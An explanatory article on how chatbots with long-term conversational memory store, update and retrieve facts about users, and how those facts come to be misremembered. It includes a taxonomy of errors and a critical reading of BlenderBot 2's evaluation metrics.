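# Misremembered facts in chatbots with long-term conversational memory

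## How a chatbot carries facts from one conversation to the next

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot have long-term conversational memory, which makes facts from a user's earlier conversations available in later ones. Typically, a language model writes short notes about the user, ordinary software stores them, and the chatbot retrieves them when the user next talks to it. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March then doesn't have to mention it again in June. But the notes can be wrong from the start or go out of date, and the chatbot may then tell users things about themselves that they never said or that are no longer true. Some researchers call this a memory hallucination; a plainer name is a misremembered fact.

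### What a language model keeps

A session is one continuous conversation between a user and a chatbot. During a session, the language model behind the chatbot draws on its training and its context window, which is the text it can read while it writes a reply. Replying does not change the model, so it has the user's previous message only if software supplies that message again. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide *Conversation state*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so they have to send the full conversation history with every request.

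A chatbot retains nothing a user told it in earlier conversations unless someone has built a memory system for it. *Blender Bot 2.0* (Facebook AI Research, 2021) called this "goldfish memory". GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model at the time) and Facebook's own first BlenderBot lost whatever a user had told them the day before. A memory system stores text and later puts some of it into the context window. So when a chatbot writes that it remembers the user's sister, either its context window contains text about a sister or the model is guessing.

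### From dialogue to reply

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, a test of memory systems, write the whole process as a chain of functions. Without their indices, it is

$$M = U(E(D)), \qquad R = R(M, q), \qquad y = A(R, q).$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $D$ is the dialogue, a sequence of pairs $(u_1, a_1), \dots, (u_N, a_N)$, where $u_i$ is the user's message at turn $i$ and $a_i$ is the assistant's reply.
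- $E$ is extraction. The component that does it is the writer, usually a language model itself. It turns conversation into memory entries, which are short pieces of text about the user or a past conversation, stored for later sessions.
- $U$ is the update step, which adds the new entries and changes or deletes old ones.
- $M$ is the resulting memory store, the collection of entries for one user.
- $q$ is a new message from the user, usually in a later session.
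- $R$ is retrieval. The retriever selects the entries in $M$ that seem relevant to $q$, and software places them in the context window. The same letter also stands for the selected entries.
- $A$ is the answering model, the language model that replies with those entries in its context window, and $y$ is the reply.

The formula takes a user's whole history at once. A working product builds the store session by session, so a more literal version would be $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, E(D_t))$, where $D_t$ is the dialogue of session $t$. An entry from two years ago may have passed through $U$ hundreds of times.

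In a short made-up conversation on 3 March, a user writes that they may apply to nursing school if their sister's asthma settles. The assistant suggests evening classes. The user does not respond to the suggestion and asks for a soup recipe, which the assistant provides. Here $N = 2$, where $u_1$ is the remark about nursing school, $a_1$ the suggestion, $u_2$ the request for a recipe and $a_2$ the recipe.

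A writer that makes no mistakes might produce two entries:

- On 3 March the user said that they may apply to nursing school if their sister's asthma settles.
- On 3 March the assistant suggested evening classes. The user did not respond to the suggestion.

The soup leaves no entry, since one request for a recipe is hardly worth storing. A more selective writer might also skip the evening classes. The store already holds an entry from January that the user works at a garden center. Neither new entry affects it, so the update step leaves it unchanged and adds both, and $M$ now contains three entries. If the user had mentioned quitting the garden center, the update step should have changed or deleted the January entry.

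On 20 May the user opens a new session and asks, "Did I ever mention going back to school?" Retrievers commonly convert the question, $q$, and every entry into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and then select the entries closest to $q$. Both March entries rank above the garden center entry, and the retriever selects just those two. The answering model replies that in March the user said they might apply to nursing school if their sister's asthma settled, and that it suggested evening classes at the time but the user didn't respond to the idea.

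Every part of that reply is right, but the answering model had no access to the March conversation. In the equations, $y$ depends on $D$ only through $R$. If the writer had dropped the word "may" from the first entry, nothing in the context window on 20 May would have shown the omission.

The retriever sometimes filters out very little. Until July 2026, for example, Claude placed one running summary of the user's past chats in every new conversation outside its separate project workspaces. With this design, $R$ is close to the whole of $M$, whatever the user asks.

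### Written entries and searches of past chats

A memory system can also store transcripts of past chats instead of written entries. It splits the transcripts into passages and searches them when a new message arrives. This system has no writer, and $M$ is just $D$ split into passages. In the nursing-school example, a search on 20 May would return both the user's sentence and the assistant's suggestion, and the answering model would have to infer that the user never took up the suggestion.

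Entries are shorter than transcripts, and an update step can correct them when the user's life changes, but transcripts keep the original wording. *Fidelity Before Structure* (Tao An, 2026) tests which gives better answers by changing only what a single memory system stores. One version kept verbatim passages of 512 characters. The other had a language model extract facts, decisions, events and other typed entries, each with a short supporting quotation. Everything after the storage step was identical, including the model that answered questions and the model that graded the answers.

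| What the system stored | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim passages | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Extracted entries | 28.0% | 45.4% |

This comparison used 699 questions on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between two speakers. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens (word fragments). In one control batch the gap was 16.3 points. An attributes 6.6 of those points to the size of the stored pieces and most of the rest to detail lost in extraction. In one of the paper's examples, a summary turns the instruction "Please use type hints everywhere" into a preference for type hints and drops the "everywhere".

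This result does not establish that transcripts are better in general. The experiments mostly used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. The gap remained with a stronger extractor, but its size in current products is unknown. Extraction also did much better than verbatim passages on an artificial test whose facts fitted the entry types exactly, passing 81.0% of questions that required combining several facts, against about 25%. The version with verbatim passages was also worse at abstention, meaning a reply that the chatbot does not know or has no record. This weakness matters a good deal here because a chatbot that fails to abstain when it should has usually made something up. The accuracy figures don't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

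When An's system stored both entries and passages, it scored 42.5% on LoCoMo, not detectably different from its score with passages alone. Several recent research designs keep both in some form. In *TA-Mem* (2026), each unit of memory contains a run of consecutive messages from the conversation, a note about them, and the time of the conversation. The original messages are included so that the answering model does not have to rely on the note alone. *JustMem* (2026) instead stores compact entries with five fields (subject, fact, date of the event, status and kind) and links each entry to the conversation it came from, so that the system can go back to the source when a question needs more detail.

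Commercial assistants also combine the designs, though not always in the way their labels suggest. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory as a set of topics and can separately search old chats, showing each search as a step in the conversation. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example of a stored entry, and says Gemini can also consult past chats. ChatGPT has had "saved memories" alongside "chat history", but OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes the latter as insights that ChatGPT gathers from past chats. Microsoft similarly says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, stores details "inferred from chat history" alongside saved memories. A feature with "chat history" in its name can therefore still include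 a component that writes memories, since something has to gather or infer these details.

None of these products is guaranteed to keep a complete record. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory does not retain every detail, and that ChatGPT looks for past context only when this is likely to improve a reply.

### From BlenderBot 2 to the assistants of 2026

BlenderBot 2, which Facebook AI Research released on 16 July 2021, already had most of these parts. It used a dedicated neural network module to write the text to store, and it kept a separate store for each person. Before generating a reply, it put whatever it had retrieved in front of the conversation history. Facebook trained it partly on human conversations that ran over several sessions.

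Memory reached a mass-market product in 2024. OpenAI began testing it with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's later account of the feature's history, dates the launch of saved memories to April, and free users had them by 5 September. ChatGPT saved these memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT also use paying subscribers' chat history, and a lighter version for free users followed from 3 June. This feature introduced what the company calls dreaming, a background process that goes through many past conversations and writes memory entries from them. The rebuilt memory that OpenAI announced on 4 June 2026, in a statement reproduced by the technology news site Thurrott, relies on that process, which also revises entries as time passes. Users now see a summary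 of what ChatGPT has stored, and some can switch back to the old list.

Google went from explicit entries to automatic ones in under a year. In November 2024 it introduced Gemini's "Saved info" for standing preferences, such as vegetarian recipes (9to5Google, 2025). Citron's *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (2025) announced on 13 February 2025 that paying users could have Gemini draw on earlier chats. That August, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* introduced a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini pick up details and preferences from past chats without being asked. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) dates this to 13 August.

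Microsoft's consumer Copilot notes preferences during chats and builds a profile of the user from them. Microsoft announced this memory feature in *Your AI Companion*, which Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Unveils New AI Features to Personalize Copilot Experience* (2025) covered on 4 April 2025. For the workplace version, Microsoft (2025) scheduled a preview of personalization from chat history for mid-November 2025 and, after revising the timeline, general availability for mid-September 2026.

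Anthropic's *Release notes* list chat search for Claude on 11 August 2025 and memory on 11 September, at first for business customers on its Team plan. Individual subscribers began to get memory on 23 October, and free users on 2 March 2026. Memory was originally a single summary that Claude rewrote every 24 hours. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced it with individual entries that Claude reads and updates during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users have been able to open, edit or delete each topic as a short file since 25 August.

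ChatGPT first made notes during the chat and now relies on a background process, while Claude has moved in the opposite direction, from a daily summary to saving during the chat. A background writer can use the whole 3 March conversation, including the user's silence about evening classes, but it condenses that conversation together with many others. A writer that saves during the chat can work from the exact words, but it may save a memory before the user has had a chance to respond.

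## What counts as a misremembered fact

A misremembered fact is a claim about the user or a past conversation that a memory system stores, or that a chatbot with such a system states, although the record does not support it or no longer supports it. The record is everything the user and the chatbot wrote to each other up to that point, including who wrote it and when. With $D_t$ again standing for the dialogue of session $t$, a claim $c$ counts as misremembered after session $t$ if

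$$D_1, \dots, D_t \not\models c.$$

Here $\models$ means "supports", in the sense that a careful reader of the whole record would take $c$ as established. Unlike a logical consequence, a supported claim can lose its support when something is added to the record. For example, if the user tells the chatbot in June that they have quit the garden center, the January entry about that job is supported until then but not afterwards.

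Storing a claim that no message supports is a mistake, even if no message contradicts it. The messages on 3 March don't indicate whether the user's sister is older than the user, so a writer that stores "older sister" has made a mistake. An entry often contains several claims, and one unsupported claim makes the entry wrong.

### Fidelity and truth

Under this definition, an entry is misremembered if it doesn't match what the user and the chatbot said, even if it is true of the user. An entry that accurately records something false the user said is not misremembered.

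Suppose the sister's doctor misread her symptoms and she never had asthma. The entry "The user's sister has asthma" then matches the conversation but is false. Now suppose the writer stores "The user has applied to nursing school" when the user only said that they may apply. The conversation doesn't support this entry, even if the user applies a week later without telling the chatbot and the entry happens to become true.

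Philosophers make the same distinction about human memory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, a memory is authentic if it matches what the person experienced and true if it matches what happened, and neither guarantees the other. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) imagines a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer. The hypochondriac did have it, though no doctor ever found it. The entry about nursing school, which is true only by luck, is the same kind of error.

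Fidelity to the record is a more useful standard than truth for judging a memory system. The system has only the record to work from, and a tester can check an entry against the transcript but usually can't check it against the user's life. An entry that is true by accident is also poor evidence that the system works, since one that turns "may apply" into "has applied" will probably do the same for the next user. The drawback is that, under this definition, a system that faithfully repeats a falsehood has not misremembered. Bernecker would not call that remembering, because in his view a memory has to be both authentic and true.

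Wording a memory as a report of what the user said avoids much of the conflict between fidelity to the conversation and truth. For example, "On 3 March the user said that their sister has asthma" stays true even if a doctor later finds that she doesn't have it. A memory worded this way is true if it matches what the user said.

Researchers have confused the two standards for years. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) traces part of the confusion to the word "factuality". Some researchers used it to mean agreement with world knowledge, and others used it to mean agreement with the source text, or faithfulness. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, illustrates the difference. If a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage.

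The choice between testing for factual correctness and testing for faithfulness to a source also affects measurements. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and compared them with automatic labels. Graders that instead tested whether a short reference answer supported every claim tended to penalize correct answers for adding true details. Most of the language models used as graders came closer to the human labels when prompted to judge factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues limit this criticism to open questions about the world, and accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a system works from a given source. Memory is a task of this second kind, so a grader who asks only whether an entry is plausible, or happens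 to be true, will pass entries that should fail.

### Errors that resemble it

If a chatbot tells a user that every nursing degree takes ten years, that is an ordinary hallucination, because the false claim is about the world and not about a past conversation. If the user mentions nursing school but the system stores nothing about it, and the chatbot later says it has no record of the subject, this is forgetting rather than misremembering.

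Chatbots also make up recollections when they have no memory store. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and identifies eight in which the user assumed that the model could recall an earlier conversation. One user explained that their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The model had no access to any such conversation, but it replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" The user had no way to tell this reply from a real recollection. The reply wasn't based on a stored entry, so correcting a memory store wouldn't have prevented it. In other chats, the model replied that it couldn't remember.

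Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, measured this tendency with and without memory. They wrote 200 questions around plausible but false memories of a user and scored how well each chatbot resisted them, from 0 (went along completely) to 100 (fully resisted). GPT-4o mini scored 68.45 without memory and between 22.2 and 26.8 with four different memory methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.4 without memory and between 14.0 and 17.1 with it. Memory made both models worse, but most of Gemini's failure was present without it, and anyone who tested Gemini only with memory would have blamed the memory system for that failure. Both models are old now, but newer ones also need to be tested without memory as a control.

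Most of OP-Bench concerns true memories that a chatbot raises where they don't belong. On questions unrelated to the user's stored preferences, GPT-4o mini's score for leaving personal details out fell from 99.94 without memory to 37.97 with the memory system MemU. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes the same problem as an agent that "may remember the right thing" but uses it too often or in the wrong context. A chatbot that mentions the user's sister's asthma when asked about taxes is tactless and may upset the user, but the memory is correct. OP-Bench's overall score averages these cases with the false memories, so it can't be used as a rate of misremembered facts.

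### Kinds of wrong entry

A chatbot can misremember the conversation of 3 March in at least five ways. Two of them involve later conversations. Suppose that in April the user mentions a second sister, who lives in Denver and is in perfect health, and that in June the user tells the chatbot they have decided against nursing school.

| Kind | Wrong entry | What the conversations contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
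| Invention | The user has two dogs. | Neither side mentioned a pet. |
| Distortion (a plan becomes a fact) | The user has applied to nursing school. | The user may apply, if the sister's asthma settles. |
| Distortion (an added cause) | The user wants to be a nurse because of their sister's asthma. | The asthma is an obstacle to applying. The user gave no reason for wanting to apply. |
| Misattribution | The user plans to take evening classes. | Only the assistant brought up evening classes. |
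| Staleness | In July: The user may apply to nursing school if their sister's asthma settles. | The user dropped the idea in June. |
| Merging | The user's sister in Denver has asthma. | One sister has asthma, and the other lives in Denver. |

The added cause may be the hardest of these errors to notice because it makes a good story, uses only things the user mentioned, and might even seem right to the user. Misattribution can also involve the wrong person, as in "The user has asthma", or the wrong status, as when a writer stores a suggestion as a decision. Each half of the merged entry is true of one sister, so checking the halves separately would not catch the error.

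A remembered fact can become stale without a clear cutoff. If the user quits the garden center and never mentions it, no message contradicts the January entry. The record still shows that the user worked there in January, but it becomes weaker evidence about the present each month, and there is no exact date when it stops supporting the entry. A dated entry avoids this problem as long as the answering model keeps the date.

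Telling invention from distortion also requires a rule. In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) call an entry fabricated only if nothing said in the conversation could have prompted it, such as a job title for a user who never mentioned work. If a statement could have prompted the entry, even remotely, they call it an over-extended inference. Their example is the entry "User has anxiety disorder" for a user who mentioned being stressed at work. They put details that the writer garbles in a separate category, as when a shellfish allergy serious enough for an EpiPen becomes a mild sensitivity. Over-extended inferences and garbled details both count as distortions in the table. Ha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 300 wrong answers into categories like these, and human reviewers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, so the distinctions seem workable.

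Philosophers sometimes define misremembering more narrowly. *Misremembering* (2016) reserves the word for errors that depend on successfully retained information about an event, and treats wholly inaccurate recollections as confabulation. By that definition, the two dogs would be a confabulation and the application to nursing school a case of misremembering. The term "misremembered fact" covers both, since the user gets a false statement about themselves either way. The difference still matters for repair, because the user can compare a distorted entry with the message it came from, which isn't possible when the entry was invented.

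### Whether omission is a hallucination

Chen and colleagues' paper on HaluMem first defines memory hallucinations more broadly, as "fabricated, erroneous, conflicting, or missing information". Fabricated information is invention, and erroneous information covers distortion, misattribution and merging. Conflicts often come from staleness, when an old entry survives next to its replacement. Missing information is omission, which leaves no claim to check against the record. The paper is inconsistent about whether omissions count as hallucinations. Its later definition leaves them out, listing fabricated and outdated memories, unresolved conflicts and incorrect retrievals, and its scoring separates omissions from hallucinations.

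*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines a category of memorization hallucinations, in which an agent uses its memory without checking it and may rely on "outdated, fabricated, or conflated memories". These correspond closely to staleness, invention and merging. The survey lists omitted details as a cause of hallucination, but it also includes wrongful deletion, which is a form of omission, and the retrieval of irrelevant entries, which may be accurate.

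Other researchers keep omission separate. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) measures separate error rates for omission, corruption of existing entries and hallucination. Ha and colleagues classify a fact that was never stored as an omission, not as contamination. *MemTrace* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Chen and colleagues and defines all its errors of extraction, updating and deletion by the loss of critical information, which leaves no obvious category for an invented entry.

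There is a reasonable case for counting omission as hallucination. A missing nut allergy can do far more harm than two imaginary dogs, and a gap in the store may lead the answering model to guess. But the combined figure is hard to interpret, as HaluMem's results for the memory system Mem0 show:

| Mem0's task in HaluMem | Hallucinated | Omitted | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updating entries, medium histories | 0.45% | 74.02% | 74.47% |
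| Answering questions, medium histories | 19.17% | 27.81% | 46.98% |
| Answering questions, long histories | 17.29% | 54.60% | 71.89% |

The rates for correct, hallucinated and omitted results add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the combined column is the error rate, and "hallucination" in this sense just means "wrong". Using the combined rate also changes the ranking. In question answering on long histories, Mem0 had the second-lowest hallucination rate of six systems but the highest combined rate. It extracted far fewer memories from the long histories than from the medium ones, and a system that stores little has fewer chances to be wrong about what it stores.

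The 0.45% is also misleading. When a system misses an update and keeps the old entry, that stale memory is a misremembered fact, but HaluMem scores it as an omission. Chen and colleagues attribute most missed updates to original entries that the system never extracted, in which case nothing stale remains. The published rates don't separate the two cases, so the share of Mem0's updates that left a misremembered fact behind could be anywhere from 0.45% to 74.47%, though it is probably much nearer the bottom of that range.

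*MemDoctor* (2026) gives another reason to report omissions separately, alongside misremembered facts. The experiment planted errors in an agent's memory, and 80% of distortions remained at the end of the dialogue, compared with 65% of omissions. After a distortion, 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The answering model can repeat the specific details in a distorted entry, but it has room to abstain when the entry is missing.

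### Hard cases

**An inference the user would accept.** From the conversation of 3 March, a writer could store "The user has a sibling." The user never wrote that, but it follows from having a sister. Bernecker's account of human memory allows this because it requires remembered content to be either identical to the original or relevantly entailed by it. Someone who saw a blue jay in a tree can therefore remember a bird in the tree. By contrast, "The user is close to their sister" is a good guess that the user would probably accept, but it is unsupported as a stored fact, since some people put off their plans for a sister out of duty. The user's likely agreement is evidence that the guess is true, but not that anyone said it. If the chatbot asks and the user confirms, the confirmation becomes part of the record and supports the entry from then on.

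A joke stored as a sincere statement is a misremembered fact. Suppose the user writes, "One more fern to water and I'm burning the place down." The entry "The user intends to burn down the garden center" is close to the user's words, but the record doesn't support it, because someone who is joking asserts very little. This error is misattribution of standing. The entry "The user joked about being tired of watering ferns" would be correct, though hardly worth storing.

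A memory entry counts as misremembered if it records a role-played character's history as the user's. For example, a user might ask to practice a job interview as Dana, a ward nurse with ten years' experience, and answer the assistant's questions in character. An entry saying that the user has worked on a ward for ten years is wrong, because that is Dana's career. This error clearly fits the definition, but the memory writer may not catch it. If the request to play Dana came forty messages earlier, the passage the writer is working from may look exactly like a nurse describing her work.

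**A user who lied.** Suppose a user falsely claims to be a nurse, hoping for a franker answer about drug doses. Unlike the joker, this user wants the chatbot to believe the claim. The entry "The user is a nurse" is false, but the system hasn't misremembered anything, because the entry is based on a statement that looked sincere. If the user later admits the lie, or other messages make it obvious, the entry counts as misremembered because the record no longer supports it. It would have been safer to write "The user said that they are a nurse."

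A summary can be accurate in every word and still mislead through what it leaves out. An example is "In March the user and the assistant talked about nursing school, and evening classes came up." Someone who reads only this will probably conclude that the user was interested in evening classes, and an answering model may tell the user so in May. If the conversation doesn't support that conclusion, the reply is clearly a misremembered fact. Whether the summary is one too depends on how much of its implied meaning counts as a claim. Under the stricter reading, an entry fails if an ordinary reader would infer something from it that the conversation doesn't support. This reading seems right for memory because the answering model often has nothing else to go on, but graders will agree less often because they will differ about what an ordinary reader would infer.

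A chatbot can give bad advice when its retriever selects the wrong entries, even if every entry is accurate. In an example from Ha and colleagues, a store contains a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, and a note that the user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. If the user asks about taking ibuprofen and the retriever ranks the warning too low, the chatbot may recommend the drug because it helped the friend, which could be dangerous if the user has asthma. This is a retrieval omission, and it counts as a misremembered fact only if the chatbot also makes a false claim about the user, such as that ibuprofen has worked for them before.

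## BlenderBot 2 and what its tests counted as remembering

Facebook's researchers tested the memory design behind BlenderBot 2 in two ways. They measured how well stored notes helped a language model predict what a person would write next, and they had people mark how often a chatbot's replies referred to earlier conversations. Neither test showed whether the chatbot remembered correctly.

The larger version of BlenderBot 2 had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the model it was based on could read only 128 tokens at a time, so its scores are no guide to ChatGPT or Claude in 2026. The tests are still worth examining because a system could do well on both tests while storing things that nobody had said.

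### Conversations between invented people

To train a chatbot that picks up where it left off, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) needed examples of people talking again after a break. Real examples are on private messaging platforms, so for *Beyond Goldfish Memory* they paid crowdworkers to write Multi-Session Chat, a set of English conversations between pairs of invented characters. Each character consists of a few sentences about traits, events and opinions. The researchers told the workers to play the character and not to talk about their own lives.

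The first session comes from an older dataset, PersonaChat, in which two strangers get acquainted. For each later session, Xu and colleagues chose a random gap of one to seven hours or one to seven days, and two workers chatted as if that much time had passed. These workers had not necessarily played the same characters before. Between sessions, other workers summarized the important points of the conversation, and the next pair used these summaries as their main reference. According to Xu, Szlam and Weston's 2022 version of *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, the pair also saw the earlier dialogues. The training data contain 4,000 histories of three sessions and 1,001 of four. The validation and test sets, with about 500 histories each, run to five sessions. The collection took about six months and more than 1,000 workers.

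A model can learn a good deal from this about how people resume a conversation, including which remarks a person thought worth noting and how someone opens a chat by asking about something the other person mentioned last time.

The tests reveal much less about misremembered facts, because the characters exist only in the text. If a character mentions one dog and the summary says two, the next worker may well play someone with two dogs, and the error then becomes part of the character. A real user knows how many dogs they have.

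The data probably also contain few changes of circumstance. No gap between sessions is longer than a week, and the instructions told workers to make sure that anything new "makes sense with the personal details already mentioned". Workers could also report partners for contradicting earlier statements, and Xu and colleagues blocked those who were reported often. These rules are sensible quality control, but real users quit jobs, change their minds and take things back, and a memory system has to handle those changes.

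### From a remark to a stored line

The memory that Xu and colleagues built on these data works in four steps:

1. After each turn (here, one message by one speaker), a summarizer reads the dialogue so far and writes a line with any new information from that message. If it finds none, it outputs "no summary".
2. Software adds the line to the memory store.
3. Before a reply, a retriever compares embeddings of the current conversation with embeddings of the stored documents and selects the best matches. Xu and colleagues tried selecting three, five or six. Treating a whole session's summary as one document worked better than treating each line separately.
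4. In the version that BlenderBot 2 uses, the encoder (the part of the network that reads) processes each selected document separately, together with the current conversation. The decoder, which writes the reply, draws on all the results at once.

In the nursing-school conversation, the summarizer should write a line about the user's plans after the first message and output "no summary" after the request for a soup recipe. Xu and colleagues stored summary lines instead of the raw dialogue because this leaves less text to search and less work for the model that replies.

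The update step, $U$ in the notation used earlier, only adds lines to the store, and Xu and colleagues describe no step that changes or deletes them. If the user quit the garden center, the store would contain both the old line and the new one, and the decoder would have to determine which was still true.

### Predicting the next message

Xu and colleagues compared different kinds of memory mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that a person wrote. For a message with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a context $C$, it is

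$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}, C)\right),$$

where $p(w_i \mid w_{<i}, C)$ is the probability that the model gives to the token the person actually wrote, given everything before it. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among seven equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The model doesn't write a reply in this test. It only assigns probabilities to someone else's.

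Memory should matter most for the first message of a new session, when there is no current conversation to go on. The perplexities for these openings on the validation set were:

| What the model had from earlier sessions | Session 2 opening | Session 5 opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.96 | 10.46 |
| Raw dialogue | 7.55 | 7.94 |
| Summaries by the trained summarizer | 7.44 | 7.81 |
| Summaries by people | 6.98 | 7.77 |

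Any record of the earlier sessions helped a lot. In session 2, including the raw dialogue raised the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens by about 32% over no history. Replacing the dialogue with the summarizer's lines raised it by only about 1.5% more, while replacing it with human summaries raised it by about 8% more.

Human summaries probably had an advantage over the raw history because the workers who wrote the openings had those same summaries in front of them. A summary therefore gave the model the topics the writer had just been reading about. This helps a lot in guessing the next message but has little to do with accuracy, so the advantage doesn't show that a good summary is better than the conversation it summarizes. Length may explain part of the advantage in later sessions, where the raw history was often too long for even a 1,024-token window, but not in session 2,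 where the whole history is a single chat of about 15 short messages. Verbatim passages did better in An's later comparison, which used questions with right answers.

A false line in the summary has almost no effect on perplexity in this test unless it bears on the next message. If the summarizer writes that the user's sister is older, which nobody said, and the user opens the next session with a remark about nursing school, the perplexity of that remark will hardly change. Perplexity also hardly changed when Xu and colleagues removed the information about how long ago the previous session took place. For session 2 openings with human summaries, it went from 6.98 to 6.97. The gaps between sessions were a week at most and the characters seldom changed, so a model could ignore time and do no worse on the test.

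### The "no summary" experiment

In the data for training the summarizer, 42% of turns are labeled "no summary" because they contain nothing worth storing. A model trained on all of these labels produced "no summary" too often, probably because the phrase is always the same, while the probability of a real summary is spread over many possible wordings. Xu and colleagues therefore trained further versions on only some of the "no summary" labels. When 5% of them are kept, they make up about 3.5% of the remaining training examples.

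| "No summary" labels kept in training | Published "sparsity" | Session 2 opening | Session 5 opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 29.1% | 7.44 | 7.81 |
| 25% | 41.4% | 7.46 | 7.94 |
| 50% | 50.7% | 7.57 | 8.11 |
| 100% | 61.8% | 7.68 | 8.25 |
| Human summaries, for comparison | 42.0% | 6.98 | 7.77 |

The second column, sparsity, is how often the model generates a summary line, according to the original caption. On that reading, the version trained on 5% of the labels wrote the fewest lines, which would make it the most cautious of the four.

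The caption must be the wrong way round, and the column gives the share of turns for which the model wrote no summary. The figure for human summaries is 42.0%, and the text gives 42% as the share of turns *without* a summary. The trend also fits this reading. The figure rises from 29.1% to 61.8% as the share of "no summary" labels kept goes up, and a model that sees more of these labels should output "no summary" more often. The 2022 version has the same caption. The discussion of whose summary matters more contains a similar slip. Xu and colleagues write that it is slightly more important to keep the summary of the model's own character, but the perplexity of session 2 openings (lower is better) was 8.40 with only that summary and 7.66 with only the partner's.

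On this reading, the version with the best perplexity at openings wrote a line for 70.9% of turns, while people wrote one for 58%. If both figures refer to the same turns, the model wrote a line where people had written none in at least 12.9% of all turns. These extra lines make up at least 18% of the lines it wrote, and more if it also skipped turns that people had summarized.

An extra line isn't necessarily false. After the request for a soup recipe, a summarizer that rarely outputs "no summary" might write "I like soup", which is a reasonable guess but not something the person said. It might also restate something true that people thought too trivial to keep. Xu and colleagues don't report how many lines were accurate, so we can't tell how many of the extra ones were unsupported. Later researchers did check stored entries against the conversations.

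The experiment gives a reason to distrust perplexity as a guide to how much a writer should store. The version trained on 25% of the labels came closest to the human rate, leaving 41.4% of turns without a line, yet it did slightly worse at every session opening than the version that wrote more. I would not make much of that gap, which is only 0.02 in session 2 and nearly disappears over whole sessions, but the trend across all four versions is steady. Perplexity favors a writer that stores too much, because a missing line makes the next message harder to predict, while an unnecessary one does little harm.

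### "Correct uses of previous sessions"

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge the chatbots directly. Each worker played a character in a fifth session with a chatbot, with a summary of the first four sessions to hand. Each conversation had 15 messages, eight of them from the chatbot. After every reply, the worker ticked boxes for whether it was engaging and whether it referred to the chatbot's own topics or the worker's, from earlier sessions or the current one. Each model received between 649 and 673 of these judgments. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the chatbot out of five.

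Facebook's dialogue research platform published a more impressive-sounding measure. The results on ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* project page include a column headed "Correct Uses of Previous Sessions", with 17.2% for BlenderBot 1, 26.7% for the best memory model and 24.3% for the released 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2. The paper has no such column. It has one rate for references to the chatbot's own topics and another for references to the other speaker's, and the first two published figures are exactly the averages of these:

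$$\frac{19.9 + 14.5}{2} = 17.2, \qquad \frac{19.6 + 33.8}{2} = 26.7.$$

The engagement scores in the same rows also match, so the numbers almost certainly come from there. The paper has no row for the released model, so the 24.3% can't be checked the same way.

Neither version of the paper describes a box for whether a reference was correct. A worker who had the summary at hand might have declined to tick the box for a garbled reference, but the described procedure did not require workers to judge accuracy. If the chatbot had asked the user from the nursing-school example "How is your asthma?", it would have misattributed the sister's asthma to the user, but the reply could still have counted as a correct use because it referred to a topic from an earlier session.

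BlenderBot 1's score of 17.2% is another reason for doubt, because Xu and colleagues call models with its 128-token limit "clearly incapable of incorporating long-term conversational context". Some of its references were probably lucky, since many people like music or have pets, and a chatbot can bring up its own character's interests without remembering anything the user said. The average also hides the most relevant result, which is that references to the other speaker's topics more than doubled, from 14.5% to 33.8%, while references to the chatbot's own topics stayed about the same. The memory clearly made the chatbot talk more about what the other person had told it, but how often it got those things right is unknown.

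In its launch announcement, Facebook AI Research credited BlenderBot 2 with a 55% improvement in its use of previous sessions and a 17% improvement in engagingness. Those percentages match the results for the best memory model, which was not trained to search the internet. The model that Facebook released used previous sessions about 41% more than BlenderBot 1 did, and its share of engaging replies was only 54.8%, compared with 53.0% for BlenderBot 1.

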